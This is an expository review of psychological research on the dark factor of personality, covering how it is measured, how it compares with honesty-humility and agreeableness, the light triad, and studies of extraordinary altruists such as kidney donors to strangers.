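Moshagen and colleagues therefore built a dedicated measure of D, using seven samples totalling more than 165,000 people. Most were volunteers who had read about D in the media and visited a website to get their score. The researchers started with 184 statements about 12 traits and rewrote about a third of them to balance the wording. For narcissism, they favoured antagonism, such as wanting rivals to fail, over self-admiration. They then dropped 27 statements that correlated weakly with the total and added five about impulse control, which left 162.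 Removing 25 with low loadings and 19 near-duplicates left 118.

They chose among these with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that repeatedly recombines the best sets found so far. A good set had high loadings on D, fitted a one-factor model well, drew on all the traits, and worked similarly for men and women and across ages and countries. This produced the D70, a measure with 70 statements, half of them reverse-worded, which they then shortened to versions with 35 and 16 statements. All three gave stable scores. When 77 people answered again about five weeks later, their two scores correlated at .90 to .95.

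A strong general factor still appeared with balanced wording, so a habit of agreeing with everything can't be the main reason for it. On the final measure, the D70, D explained 85% of the common variance, up from 78%, and six traits had no variance of their own left, including entitlement, which Horsten and colleagues count among the more distinctive dark traits. These findings are less impressive because, as the researchers say, they come partly from choosing statements for their relation to D. The researchers advise against using the D70 to measure psychopathy or any other specific trait.

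Good fit to a one-factor model was also one of the selection criteria, so it is not very surprising that the 35- and 16-statement versions fit such a model acceptably. They did so in new samples, so the fit wasn't just chance in the original samples, but it could still be a result of the selection. However, the selection hardly changed who scored high. D70 scores correlated at .97 with the total of all 162 statements, though the same 70 statements, or slightly different versions of them, count toward both scores.

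*Themes of the dark core of personality* (Bader, Hartung and Hilbig, 2021) identifies five themes within D: callousness, deceitfulness, narcissistic entitlement, sadism and vindictiveness. These only partly match the dark triad, since neither Machiavellianism nor psychopathy is a theme, while vindictiveness is. *Reimagining malevolence*, a literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar criticism of the triad and reports that callousness, manipulativeness, rivalry and spitefulness are among the most central and closely related dark traits.

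All of these results come from self-ratings, so the evaluative bias that complicates the general factor of personality could affect them too. Someone with a low opinion of themselves might admit to greed, spite and deceit alike. Bader, Horsten and colleagues (2022) later compared self-ratings with other people's ratings in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality in German*. But as with the general factor, agreement on total scores is weaker evidence than a correlation across both traits and raters, such as between self-rated greed and a friend's rating of spitefulness.

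### How many traits does it take?

Spearman held that it doesn't matter much which mental tests you use to measure general intelligence, as long as there are enough of them and they are demanding enough. Scientific American's *The Dark Core of Personality* describes this principle, the "indifference of the indicator". The D researchers make the same claim about dark traits. In the 2018 paper, they repeatedly calculated D from random subsets of the statements, and the results correlated very highly with D from the full set.

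Horsten and colleagues ran a much larger version with 1,676 German adults and 16 dark trait scales. They calculated D from all 16 scales, then from each of the 63,002 combinations of two to eleven scales, and correlated each of these scores with the full one. The median correlation was .96. Combinations of four scales typically reached .90, and with six or more it hardly mattered which scales they used.

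The common core of the dark triad correlated at .85 with full D, slightly below the median of .86 for sets of three traits. Adding sadism to make the dark tetrad left the correlation at .85, while the median for sets of four was .90. The narcissism scale lowered both correlations because it mainly measures self-admiration. With a different narcissism scale that includes rivalry, both rose to .88. So researchers who control for "the dark core" using only the triad are controlling for something a little different from D.

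Each reduced version is part of the full one, so some correlation between them is guaranteed. Even if the 16 traits were completely unrelated, the sum of any 11 would correlate at √(11/16), or .83, with the sum of all 16. For four traits the figure would be only √(4/16), or .50, so the .90 that Horsten and colleagues found requires the traits to correlate with one another, but nothing more. If all 16 traits correlated at .50 with one another, the sum of four would correlate at about .92 with the sum of 16, whatever made the traits correlate. (This comparison is rough because Horsten and colleagues used factor scores instead of sums.) The choice of traits would matter just as little if the correlations came from Thomson's many small influences as if they came from a single dark disposition. The result is useful for designing studies, but it adds little evidence for a common core beyond the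 correlations among the traits.

Sadism is an awkward case for the theory. Sets of four traits that included it did slightly worse than most, and it appeared in a majority of the very worst small sets, as did greed and entitlement. If only the harmless parts of a trait lie outside D, sadism should be among the best indicators, because no part of it seems harmless. It may do poorly because few people agree that hurting others would be exciting, and a scale on which almost everyone scores low tends to correlate weakly with other scales.

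### Justifying beliefs

The beliefs are the most unusual part of the definition, and the evidence that they belong in it is mixed. Moshagen and colleagues had participants complete the D70 and, ten days later, other questionnaires. D correlated at about .60 with the view that some groups should dominate others, at about .50 with distrust, and at .92 with the belief that the world is a ruthless competition, but only at .28 or below with the belief that the world is full of dangerous people.

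A correlation of .92 suggests that the two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing, and their content does overlap. The competition scale includes a statement about having to be ruthless at times, and the D70 was drawn from a pool that included Machiavellianism statements chosen for their cynical view of the world. D includes justifying beliefs by definition, so a measure of D should correlate with them. The correlation means that the measure fits the definition, but it isn't independent evidence that the beliefs and the selfish conduct belong together.

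In *Making rights from wrongs*, Hilbig, Moshagen and colleagues (2022) tried to use D to connect two explanations of harmful behaviour, drawing on six online studies with more than 25,000 participants. Personality researchers have tended to explain such behaviour by stable dark traits. Social psychologists and behavioural economists have pointed instead to norms and to excuses in the situation, which let people do harm and still think well of themselves. On this view, people high in D hold general beliefs about the world that already give them an excuse, even when the situation doesn't. For example, someone who believes that everyone cheats can regard their own cheating as merely prudent.

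One result from the 2019 paper fits uneasily with this. People read a description of a caring, fair and kind person and rated how important it was to them to be like that. Those higher in D rated it less important (correlations between -.65 and -.73). If people high in D care less about being good, it isn't obvious why they need to justify being bad. They may want to see themselves as realistic or deserving instead of kind, and the beliefs would support that equally well. Or the beliefs may come afterwards, when a person who has often exploited others concludes that this is how the world works. Correlations between questionnaires can't distinguish these possibilities.

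### Is the dark factor only about harm to others?

If the definition of D is right, D should be related most closely to harming others, and less to behaviour that mainly puts oneself at risk. Tiwari and colleagues therefore examined risk-taking. They note that the definition of D doesn't imply a taste for risk, but they still expected a positive relation. For example, people who feel entitled to large gains may overestimate their chances, and people who harm others risk revenge.

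In two studies with 99 and 224 participants, D correlated with self-reported risk-taking. The correlations were .28 and .24 for financial risks, .33 and .40 for health risks such as not wearing a seat belt, and .44 and .31 for recreational risks such as skiing a run that is too difficult. Part of this reflects age and sex, which are related to D. Controlling for them and for language proficiency in the smaller study reduced the recreational correlation from .44 to .25, and the financial one was no longer statistically significant. A third study measured risk-taking with a behavioural task and found no relation with D.

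A single task can be a poor measure of general behavior, so the null result doesn't prove that people high in D are no more reckless than others. But the self-report correlations are a problem for a strict reading of D either way. If they reflect real recklessness, D scores measure something beyond a willingness to harm others, perhaps the disinhibition that the researchers tried to leave out. If they come from how people describe themselves, that could also explain some of the correlation among the dark traits.

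## Is the dark factor just low honesty-humility?

Honesty-humility, a HEXACO trait more than a decade older than the dark factor (D), looks much like the reverse of D. People who score low on it tend to cheat, flatter and think themselves superior. If D is only the low end of honesty-humility, psychologists have again given one trait two names, and an honest, humble person will be low in whatever the dark traits share. But D may be wider, in which case people high in D lack more than honesty and humility.

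### Four facets, seven languages

*Psychopathy, Machiavellianism, and Narcissism in the Five-Factor Model and the HEXACO model* (Lee and Ashton, 2005) divides honesty-humility into four narrower traits, or facets. *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and low Honesty-Humility* (Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues, 2021) quotes some of the statements used to measure honesty-humility.

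- **Fairness** is a tendency to avoid fraud and corruption. People low in it agree that they would steal a million dollars if they knew they could never get caught.
- **Sincerity** means being genuine with other people. Those who lack it flatter others, or pretend to like them, to get favours.
- **Greed avoidance** is a lack of interest in wealth, luxury and signs of status. A low scorer would enjoy belonging to a fancy casino.
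- **Modesty** is the absence of a sense of superiority or entitlement. Agreeing with "I am special and superior in many ways" counts against it.

Honesty-humility came out of lexical studies and was not designed as the opposite of the dark traits. In these studies, researchers collect a language's personality adjectives, ask people to rate themselves on them, and look for factors in the ratings. English studies had repeatedly produced the Big Five, but when Ashton, Lee and others reviewed eight studies in Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Korean and Polish, they found a similar set of six factors. The extra factor had words such as "sincere", "fair" and "modest" at one end and "sly", "greedy" and "pretentious" at the other. A later analysis of 1,710 English adjectives also found this factor.

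This history makes any overlap with D more informative, because the people who compiled those adjective lists weren't collecting dark traits, yet the words still formed a factor much like the opposite of D.

### The case for a single trait

Lee and Ashton gave 164 students questionnaires on the dark triad, the Big Five and HEXACO. Honesty-humility was the only broad trait that correlated strongly with all three dark traits.

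| | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | -.72 | -.57 | -.53 |
| Fairness | -.75 | -.61 | -.32 |
| Sincerity | -.57 | -.44 | -.22 |
| Greed avoidance | -.49 | -.31 | -.48 |
| Modesty | -.62 | -.50 | -.62 |
| Big Five agreeableness | -.39 | -.44 | -.04 |

At the facet level, narcissism is more strongly associated with low humility than with low honesty. Narcissists in this sample were likely to be immodest, but only slightly more likely than average to be insincere.

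If honesty-humility were the only link between the dark traits, the correlation between any two of them would be the product of their correlations with it, as in a one-factor model. For psychopathy and narcissism, the product is .72 × .53 = .38, and the students' actual correlation was .37. For psychopathy and Machiavellianism, it is .41, well below the actual .66, though Persson suspects that these two are one trait measured twice. For Machiavellianism and narcissism, it is .30, above the actual .17. Lee and Ashton did a fuller calculation with all six HEXACO traits, which predicted correlations of .32, .47 and .23 for the same three pairs. The Big Five predicted .03, .21 and .01, so they explained little of what the dark traits share.

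In 2018 Hodson and colleagues, who included Ashton and Lee, used four samples totalling 1,402 people to estimate the correlation between honesty-humility and the common factor of the dark triad. They estimated it at -.95, so the two share about 90% of their variance. If that estimate is right, the dark core is almost the same thing as low honesty-humility.

### What a latent correlation removes

The -.95 is a correlation between factors, also called latent variables. Correlations between ordinary scores are weaker because scores contain random error. If two questionnaires measure exactly the same trait, and 80% of the variance in each score reflects the trait while the rest is random error, the scores will correlate at only .80. A latent correlation is meant to correct for this error, so it is the better guide to whether two traits are the same. It can't remove errors that both questionnaires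 share, such as a person's flattering view of themselves.

Because Hodson's team had used only one short questionnaire for the dark triad, Stefanek, Flakus and colleagues (2025), in *The dark core and honesty-humility*, gave 677 Poles, mostly young women, longer ones that yielded six dark scales. The average of the six scales correlated at -.71 with honesty-humility, and the latent correlation was stronger, at -.91.

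Random error explains only part of that jump. The average counts all six scales equally, including boldness and narcissistic self-admiration, which correlated at just -.16 and -.22 with honesty-humility. The latent factor captures only what the scales share, so it depends mostly on those that correlate well with the others, such as Machiavellianism, meanness and narcissistic rivalry. These three correlated at about -.65 with honesty-humility. The -.91 is the correlation for the shared core of the triad, and a person's dark triad score is a much rougher guide to their honesty-humility.

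Stefanek and colleagues nevertheless argue that the dark triad factor and honesty-humility are distinct, because they relate differently to revengefulness. When the researchers used both to predict revengefulness, only the dark triad factor made a statistically significant contribution. Revengefulness is a reasonable trait to test because HEXACO places forgiveness under agreeableness, not honesty-humility.

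This is weak evidence. The estimate for the dark triad factor was .32, with a confidence interval from .01 to .65, so the true effect could be close to zero. The two predictors correlate at -.91, which leaves the model very little information to separate their effects. The fact that one is significant and the other is not also doesn't show that the two differ. In the simple correlations, honesty-humility was related to revengefulness at -.55, slightly more strongly than any of the six dark scales was. The model also fitted poorly on one of the two usual indices.

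### The case for two traits

Horsten and colleagues, including the psychologists who proposed D, compared it with low honesty-humility in four studies with more than 2,500 people. Across the studies, the two shared about 66% of their variance. The researchers point out that distinct things can still correlate strongly, as foot length and body weight do at about .8.

The main tool is incremental validity, which is how much one measure predicts beyond what another already predicts. If D and honesty-humility were the same trait, neither should add anything to the other. In the fourth study, the two together explained 59% of the variance in empathic concern, or feeling for people in trouble. Adding D to a model with honesty-humility raised the explained variance by 35 percentage points, while adding honesty-humility to a model with D raised it by 2.

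In the first study, 1,261 German adults completed questionnaires on HEXACO and nine dark traits in 2014, and 470 of them answered the dark trait questionnaires again almost four years later. The researchers used D and honesty-humility from 2014 to predict each dark trait in 2018. When predicting a trait, they left its own statements out of D to keep the test fair. *Manoeuvering through the jangle jungle* (Horsten, 2023), a thesis that includes later corrections to the results, reports that D improved the prediction of all nine traits. Honesty-humility improved it only for entitlement, self-interest and the self-admiring kind of narcissism.

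However, the test favours D, because a factor extracted from eight dark trait questionnaires has an advantage in predicting the ninth, especially when some of the statements are nearly the same. The researchers reran the analysis with random sets of ten statements for D, to match the ten for honesty-humility, and got similar results. So the number of statements doesn't explain D's advantage, but their similar content still might. The model also didn't include each trait's level in 2014, so the results show that D predicts dark traits four years ahead, as any stable trait might, but not that it changes them.

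The other three studies tested differences that the definitions imply. Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions about whether the dark factor or low honesty-humility would be more closely related to each outcome.

| Outcome | Correlation with D | Correlation with low honesty-humility |
|---|---|---|
| Pretentiousness (wanting social recognition) | .58 | .74 |
| Distrust | .47 | .27 |
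| Seeing the world as threatening | .18 | .11 |
| Callousness | .86 | .54 |
| Empathic concern | -.76 | -.41 |
| Spiteful choices with money | .13 | .19 |

All but the last came out as predicted. Low honesty-humility includes a wish for wealth and status, so it is associated with showing off. D includes beliefs that justify harm, so it is associated with distrust. HEXACO places empathy under emotionality, not honesty-humility.

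The spite test was the only one that measured behaviour directly. People divided points worth real money between themselves and a stranger, and some options let them give up their own points to reduce the stranger's. Taking pleasure in harm is one of the features that should set D apart, so D should have predicted these choices better than low honesty-humility did. It didn't, and the two together explained only 4% of the variance. Horsten and colleagues suggest that people may not find it satisfying to hurt a stranger they can't see. That is plausible, but the evidence for this difference still comes only from questionnaires.

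Callousness is one of the five themes within D, and a measure of D includes statements about feeling sorry for upsetting people. The measure's correlation of .86 with a callousness scale therefore mostly reflects shared content. The distrust result is more informative, since it hardly changed when the researchers dropped the measure's one statement about trust.

*The dark core of personality and socially aversive psychopathology* (Hilbig, Thielmann and colleagues, 2021) put D to a harder test, using outcomes from clinical psychology. The study measured D, all six HEXACO traits, and narcissistic, antisocial, paranoid and borderline tendencies in 2,329 people, then measured those tendencies again in 668 of them about eight months later. D predicted all four tendencies beyond the six HEXACO traits combined. It did so even after controlling for the first measurement of the same tendency, which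 had used a different questionnaire. Paranoid and borderline tendencies aren't on the usual lists of dark traits, so this result depends less on choosing outcomes that are themselves dark traits. But each HEXACO trait was measured with only ten statements. Short scales measure traits with some error, so controlling for them can leave part of a trait uncontrolled, and D may pick up that part.

### Low agreeableness as a third candidate

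Agreeableness was the first broad trait that researchers suggested as the core of the dark triad. How well it fits that role depends heavily on the questionnaire. Lee and Ashton gave students the Big Five Inventory, whose agreeableness scale contains little about honesty, and found no relation between agreeableness and narcissism. The NEO Personality Inventory, another widely used Big Five questionnaire, includes straightforwardness and modesty in agreeableness, so its scale covers much of what HEXACO calls honesty-humility. HEXACO's own agreeableness scale is narrower than either, and it correlated at only -.10 to -.16 with the dark triad traits in the same students.

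*Examining the conceptual and empirical distinctiveness of Agreeableness and "dark" personality items* (Vize, Miller and Lynam, 2020) reports a latent correlation of -.90 between agreeableness and D. It concludes that D is simply antagonism, the opposite of agreeableness. Its agreeableness measure was very broad, with 104 statements from several questionnaires, including some that measure honesty-humility and altruism in HEXACO. Moshagen and colleagues had used five standard agreeableness scales and found a correlation of only -.64.

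Supporters of D accuse their critics of the jingle fallacy, which is the reverse of the jangle fallacy and means treating different things as the same because they share a name. In *Testing the equivalence of the aversive core of personality*, Horsten, Thielmann and colleagues (2024) gave 1,156 Germans the same 104 statements and the 70-statement measure of D. The latent correlation between D and the agreeableness blend was only -.59. On measures taken about two weeks later, D better predicted exploitativeness and beliefs that excuse harm, while the agreeableness blend was slightly better at predicting sociability and closeness to others.

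The gap between -.90 and -.59 comes largely from the statistical model. Vize, Miller and Lynam built each factor from total scale scores, while Horsten and colleagues used a bifactor model of the individual statements. When Horsten and colleagues reanalyzed their own data using total scale scores, the correlation strengthened to -.78. They also applied the bifactor model to Vize, Miller and Lynam's data, and the shared variance fell from about 80% to 40%.

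They prefer the bifactor model because the other model fitted their data badly. But the general agreeableness factor in the bifactor model was rather weak. It explained 45% of what the statements in a typical agreeableness theme had in common, compared with 74% for D. So the comparison leaves out much of agreeableness, and the -.59 may understate the overlap as much as the -.90 overstates it.

### Why the estimates disagree

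The main estimates, ignoring the minus signs, are these:

| Study | Dark core | Compared with | Latent correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodson and colleagues | Dark triad, one short questionnaire | Honesty-humility | .95 | 90% |
| Stefanek and colleagues | Dark triad, six scales | Honesty-humility | .91 | 83% |
| Horsten and colleagues, study 1 | Nine dark traits | Honesty-humility | .80 | 64% |
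| Study 2 | Nine dark traits | Honesty-humility | .87 | 76% |
| Study 3 | D, 35 statements | Honesty-humility | .82 | 67% |
| Study 4 | D, 16 statements | Honesty-humility | .63 | 40% |
| Moshagen and colleagues | D | Five agreeableness scales | .64 | 41% |
| Vize, Miller and Lynam | D | Broad agreeableness blend | .90 | 81% |
| Horsten, Thielmann and colleagues | D, 70 statements | Broad agreeableness blend | .59 | 35% |

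The dark triad's core overlaps more with low honesty-humility than D does. Horsten and colleagues attribute this to the wider set of traits behind D, which includes spite and sadism and so adds vengefulness and cruelty that honesty-humility doesn't cover. This is probably right, but it can't be the whole explanation, because their four estimates of the overlap range from 40% to 76%. The questionnaire and the sample affect the estimate about as much as the choice between the triad and D. Their single factor for honesty-humility also fitted the answers poorly in all four studies, perhaps because its four facets are fairly distinct, so these latent correlations are less exact than they appear.

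Schreiber and Marcus (2020), in *The Place of the "Dark Triad" in General Models of Personality*, combined 108 samples totaling 40,818 people. Honesty-humility loaded strongly on the dark triad's common factor (-.69), but agreeableness (-.39) and conscientiousness (-.17) also loaded on it. The core of the triad therefore looks like a mixture of traits, mostly dishonesty and arrogance. Schreiber and Marcus also found no single factor above this dark factor, stability and plasticity, which is further evidence against one general dimension of good and bad personality.

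Horsten and colleagues regard such mixtures as proof that D can't be low honesty-humility, because the six HEXACO traits are supposed to be independent and D correlates at -.45 with HEXACO agreeableness. In practice the traits are only roughly independent. Lee and Ashton found correlations of about .30 to .40 between honesty-humility and agreeableness, so low honesty-humility would have a negative correlation with agreeableness not far from D's. The argument from independence therefore supports their conclusion less than the results on distrust and empathy do.

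### What is fact and what is naming

Part of the disagreement is about the word "agreeableness". Both sides accept that a blend of agreeableness and honesty-humility comes close to D. They disagree about whether that blend can still be called agreeableness, because it correlates at .57 with conscientiousness and the Big Five are meant to be nearly uncorrelated. Scholz (2022), in *Beyond low Agreeableness*, proposes using agreeableness for the emotional side of antagonism, and honesty-humility and D for behaviour and beliefs. This may help researchers communicate, but it only changes how the traits are labelled.

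The standard for deciding that two traits are the same is also partly a matter of convention. Horsten argues that researchers can never prove two traits identical, only look for differences and fail to find them. This is sound, but with enough participants almost any two questionnaires will differ on something, even if they are meant to measure the same trait, so it is more useful to ask how large the differences are. Honesty-humility is clearly a far better candidate than a "fast life history strategy", roughly a preference for quick rewards over long-term investment, which some evolutionary psychologists had proposed as the dark core. Horsten's thesis also tested this strategy, which shared only about 9% of its variance with D.

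In the fourth study, honesty-humility correlated at .41 with empathic concern, which means that about 63% of people who are above average in one are above average in the other. Honest and humble people tend to be more compassionate, but honesty-humility doesn't account for most of the difference between caring and callous people. Agreeableness matters more. In Moshagen and colleagues' comparison, adding agreeableness to D improved the prediction of empathic concern by 39 percentage points.

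None of these studies shows whether D is one disposition or several that happen to combine in the dark traits. Suppose low honesty-humility, low agreeableness and low conscientiousness are uncorrelated, and that every dark trait loads .6 on the first, .4 on the second and .2 on the third. Any two dark traits will then correlate at .36 + .16 + .04 = .56. A single dark disposition on which every trait loads .75 would produce the same correlation. In the first case, someone could become much more honest and get a lower D score without becoming any more patient or conscientious.

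## Is goodness the mirror image of darkness?

A low score on the dark factor (D) means that a person doesn't harm others for gain, but not necessarily that they help anyone. Someone who never cheats or gloats, but also never helps a stranger, can score very low. Research on dark traits therefore leaves open whether people who lack them are good or merely harmless.

Malevolence and benevolence may be opposite ends of a single dimension. If so, perfect measures of them would correlate at -1, and nobody could be high on both. Or they may be two related but partly independent dimensions. Then some people would be both ruthless and generous, like a businessman who cheats his suppliers and pays for a hospital, and others would do little harm and little good.

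### The light triad

Kaufman, Yaden and colleagues (2019), in *The Light vs. Dark Triad of Personality*, tried to measure the benevolent side directly. They wrote 36 statements that expressed the opposite of the dark triad without simply reversing existing dark triad statements. After 387 people answered them, most of the usual tests for the number of factors indicated four. They dropped the factor about secure self-esteem because only two statements loaded well on it, and kept four statements for each of the other three.

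They named the resulting traits the light triad. Faith in humanity is the belief that people are basically good ("I think people are mostly good"). Humanism means valuing each individual ("I tend to applaud the successes of other people"). Kantianism, a slightly playful counterpart to Machiavellianism, means treating people as ends and not as mere means ("I prefer honesty over charm").

Across four online samples totaling 1,518 people, light triad scores correlated at -.48 with dark triad scores, so each predicts only 23% of the variation in the other.

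Some of that remainder is random error. The light triad scale had a reliability of .84, meaning that 84% of the variance in its scores isn't random error. If the dark triad questionnaires were equally reliable, the correlation without random error would be about -.48 / .84 = -.57, or 33% shared variance. Narcissism also weakens the correlation, since it correlated at only -.20 with the light triad. Without narcissism, the uncorrected correlation would be about -.54 instead of -.48. Neither adjustment brings the correlation close to -1.

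Kaufman and colleagues plotted everyone's scores but did not count how many people were high or low on both triads. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of -.48 implies that about 17% of people are above average on both and another 17% are below average on both. Only about 2% would be in the top quarter of both, compared with 6% if the triads were unrelated.

### Three types of people?

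Other researchers have looked for such mixed people with latent profile analysis, a method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores. Neumann, Kaufman and colleagues (2020), in *Light and dark trait subtypes of human personality*, applied it to 35,270 visitors to a website where people could test their light and dark traits, and then to the 1,518 people from the earlier study. Skvarc, Patafio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond good and evil*, used the same method with Australian adults. All three analyses sorted people into three groups.

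| Sample | Mostly light | In between | Mostly dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Kaufman and colleagues' participants | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| Australian adults | 21% | 71% | 9% |

No group was high on both triads or low on both, but the grouping method could produce this result even if light and dark traits don't form a single line. When two scores correlate negatively, people vary most along the direction from light to dark, so a method that splits them into three groups tends to divide them along that direction and put people with mixed scores in the middle group. The share of "dark" people also ranges from 7% to 26%, so the boundaries depend heavily on the sample and the questionnaires.

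The Australian groups fit poorly on a single line from dark to good. The benevolent group scored 2.09 standard deviations higher than the middle group on humanism, but only 0.23 lower on Machiavellianism and 0.12 lower on psychopathy. Skvarc and colleagues infer that malevolence is a deficit in normal human prosociality rather than the presence of something pathological.

Their groups are poor evidence for that. Everyone in the benevolent group averaged at least 4.5 out of 5 on humanism, and nobody in the malevolent group averaged more than 2.75 on faith in humanity. These two light scales seem to have mostly determined who went into which group. If so, we should expect the groups to differ a lot in light traits and only a little in dark ones. The "malevolent" group averaged 3.0 on Machiavellianism, the midpoint of the scale.

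### What each triad predicts

In Kaufman and colleagues' results, neither triad correlates more strongly than the other with every outcome. If the two triads measured opposite ends of one line, the one that measured it better should do so. The last two columns below use their correlations to estimate roughly what each triad predicts when the other is held constant.

| Outcome | Correlation with light triad | Correlation with dark triad | Light triad, dark held constant | Dark triad, light held constant |
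|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | .56 | -.27 | .56 | .00 |
| Life satisfaction | .37 | -.11 | .41 | .09 |
| Money given to charity | .27 | -.22 | .21 | -.12 |
| Aggression | -.39 | .53 | -.18 | .45 |
| Selfishness | -.53 | .69 | -.26 | .57 |
| Desire for power | -.17 | .61 | .16 | .69 |

The light triad predicts empathy and life satisfaction better than the dark triad does, but it is worse at predicting aggression, selfishness and the desire for power. On these estimates, adding someone's dark triad score to their light triad score does not improve the prediction of their empathy.

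The charity result is the only one based on behaviour. Participants received a 70-cent bonus and chose how much to donate to Save the Children. The two triads predicted donations about equally well, though not very well. Keeping the money harms nobody in the ordinary sense, so a person could keep all of it and still be low in D.

Extraversion is an even clearer problem for the idea of a single line from dark to good, because outgoing people scored a little higher on both the light triad and the dark triad (a correlation of .24 with each). A trait can't rise towards both ends of the same line. However, the dark triad's link with extraversion may come largely from the self-admiring side of narcissism and not from its core.

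### Is it only the wording?

Agreeing with any of the 12 light triad statements raises a person's light score, and agreeing with most dark triad statements raises their dark score. People who tend to agree with everything therefore score higher on both, which hides some of the negative correlation. Suppose light and dark are opposite ends of one line, and a quarter of the variance in each score comes from this tendency to agree. The line contributes -.75 to the correlation and the tendency contributes +.25, for a total of -.50, almost exactly what Kaufman and colleagues found.

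Wording can create false dimensions. Self-esteem questionnaires mix favourable and unfavourable statements, and a study cited in *Construct-irrelevant item attributes* found factors that reflected the direction of the wording rather than self-esteem. *How does item wording affect participants' responses in Likert scale?* adds that people may think differently when judging positive and negative statements, so the problem may go beyond a habit of agreeing. Wording might also explain part of the pattern in the table above, since questionnaires on empathy and aggression differ in tone much as the two triads do.

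A habit of agreeing with statements probably doesn't explain everything. The extraversion scale has as many reversed statements as straightforward ones, so the habit's effect largely cancels out and can't easily make extraversion correlate positively with both triads.

The three light traits also relate quite differently to the dark triad, although their statements all point in the same direction. Kantianism correlated at -.56 with the dark triad, while humanism and faith in humanity each correlated at -.30. After the same correction for random error as before, the correlations are about -.75 for Kantianism, -.38 for humanism and -.37 for faith in humanity. Kantianism correlated more strongly with the dark triad than with humanism (.41) or faith in humanity (.34).

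A simple explanation is that the Kantianism statements are largely about not using people, as in "I don't feel comfortable overtly manipulating people to do something I want", whereas the statements for the other two traits are about liking, valuing and trusting them. Not exploiting people is fairly close to the opposite of darkness, but warmth towards them is much less closely tied to it.

This also makes the light triad a rather loose cluster. A one-factor model fitted the 12 statements poorly, while a model with three correlated factors fitted well. If a single factor, the light core, accounts for the three correlations, Kantianism's loading on it is only .48, so the core explains less than a quarter of Kantianism's variance.

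### New names for old traits

The light triad correlated at .79 with agreeableness on the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-statement questionnaire, so the two share 62% of their variance. If both questionnaires have a reliability of .84, the latent correlation is about .94. Critics can reasonably ask whether the light triad is anything more than agreeableness. Denissen, Soto and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to add a scale for prosocial and antisocial traits to the same questionnaire. Their scale agreed well with measures of dark traits and honesty-humility, but they couldn't separate it well enough from agreeableness.

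Kaufman and colleagues tested whether the light triad overlaps with agreeableness and, where they had measured it, honesty-humility by controlling for these traits. The light triad's correlation with empathy fell from .56 to .26, with life satisfaction from .37 to .21, and with charitable giving from .27 to .15. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect error in the control measures. The correlation with believing that "humans are good" fell proportionally less, from .54 to .34, but the light triad scale includes nearly the same statement.

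The dark triad has the same weakness. Its correlation with charitable giving shrank from -.22 to -.02 with these controls. *Shedding light on the Light Triad* (Lukić and Živanović, 2021) found that broad personality traits account for the light traits no better than they account for the dark ones, though the light traits predicted adverse outcomes poorly. Anyone who rejects the light triad as redundant should probably reject the dark triad too.

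However, the triads overlap with different broad traits. In Kaufman and colleagues' data, the dark triad correlated most strongly with honesty-humility (-.73), which correlated at only .48 with the light triad. *Personality within the Light and Dark Triad Dimensions* (Bonfá-Araujo, 2026) found a similar division among 187 Brazilian adults. Higher honesty-humility went with a lower dark triad score, and higher agreeableness and extraversion went with a higher light triad score.

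So the two dimensions may be mostly the familiar difference between honesty-humility and agreeableness. Those two traits correlated at about .30 to .40 in Lee and Ashton's samples, fairly close to the .48 correlation between the light triad and a reversed dark triad.

### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Questionnaires are a limited way to identify very good people, because agreeing that one values others requires no sacrifice. Abigail Marsh and her colleagues have instead studied people who donated a kidney to a stranger. About 4,000 people in the United States did so between 2001 and 2022, according to an estimate cited in *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a paper on vegetarian children.

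Some researchers describe these donors as the opposite of psychopaths, partly because of the amygdala, a brain structure that helps process fear. The review *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that donors had a larger right amygdala than other people, after adjusting for overall brain size, and responded more strongly to fearful faces. People with psychopathy tend to have a smaller amygdala, and they respond less strongly to emotional faces. Marsh and colleagues have proposed that antisocial and prosocial behaviour lie on one spectrum with a shared mechanism.

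A larger study, *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023), compared 207 ordinary adults with 347 "extraordinary altruists". The altruists were 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, 68 who had given one to a specific person, 55 bone marrow or stem cell donors, 53 humanitarian aid workers, 27 people with medals for heroic rescues and 12 liver donors. Everyone completed the HEXACO personality questionnaire and measures of empathy, psychopathy and risk-taking.

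Honesty-humility separated the altruists from the comparison group most consistently. Five of the six altruist groups scored higher on it, and the exception was the tiny group of liver donors, whose average was similar. Four groups were also less prone to personal distress, the tendency to become upset on one's own account in an emergency. No other trait set apart more than three groups. When the researchers compared the altruists with samples drawn from a database of 347,192 people, honesty-humility was the only HEXACO trait that clearly differed.

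They also measured social discounting, or how much less people value a benefit as it goes to someone more distant from them. In 275 of the participants, they estimated how much money each person would give up for the closest person in their life, for a near-stranger at number 100, and for several people in between. They used the formula

*v* = *V*₀ / (1 + *kN*),

where *v* is the amount a person would give up, *N* is the recipient's social distance, *V*₀ is the amount without any discount, and *k* is how steeply generosity falls with distance. For people who had given a kidney to a stranger, *k* was about a quarter of the comparison group's. If *k* is .06 for a typical person, the amount they would give up for number 100 is 1 / (1 + 6), or 14% of the undiscounted amount. With *k* at .015, it is 40%. Donors, in other words, seem to care about strangers more nearly as other people care about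 their friends.

*Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 kidney donors with 58 similar adults. The donors were more concerned about harm, but not about any of the other moral concerns measured. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, the groups did not differ in basic values. The researchers say the donors' moral thinking was generally the opposite of that seen in psychopathy.

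The honesty-humility result is the best support here for treating goodness and darkness as opposite ends of a single dimension, since the trait that exploitative people lack is unusually strong in people who make large sacrifices. But the participants described themselves after their good deeds, and those deeds may have changed how they saw themselves.

Comparing extreme groups is also a weak test. Suppose benevolence and malevolence are separate dimensions that correlate at -.48. People three standard deviations above the mean in benevolence would average about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean in malevolence, so kidney donors should look like the opposite of psychopaths whether there is one dimension or two. Low psychopathy is common, but giving a kidney to a stranger is extremely rare, so something besides the absence of dark traits must motivate the donors.

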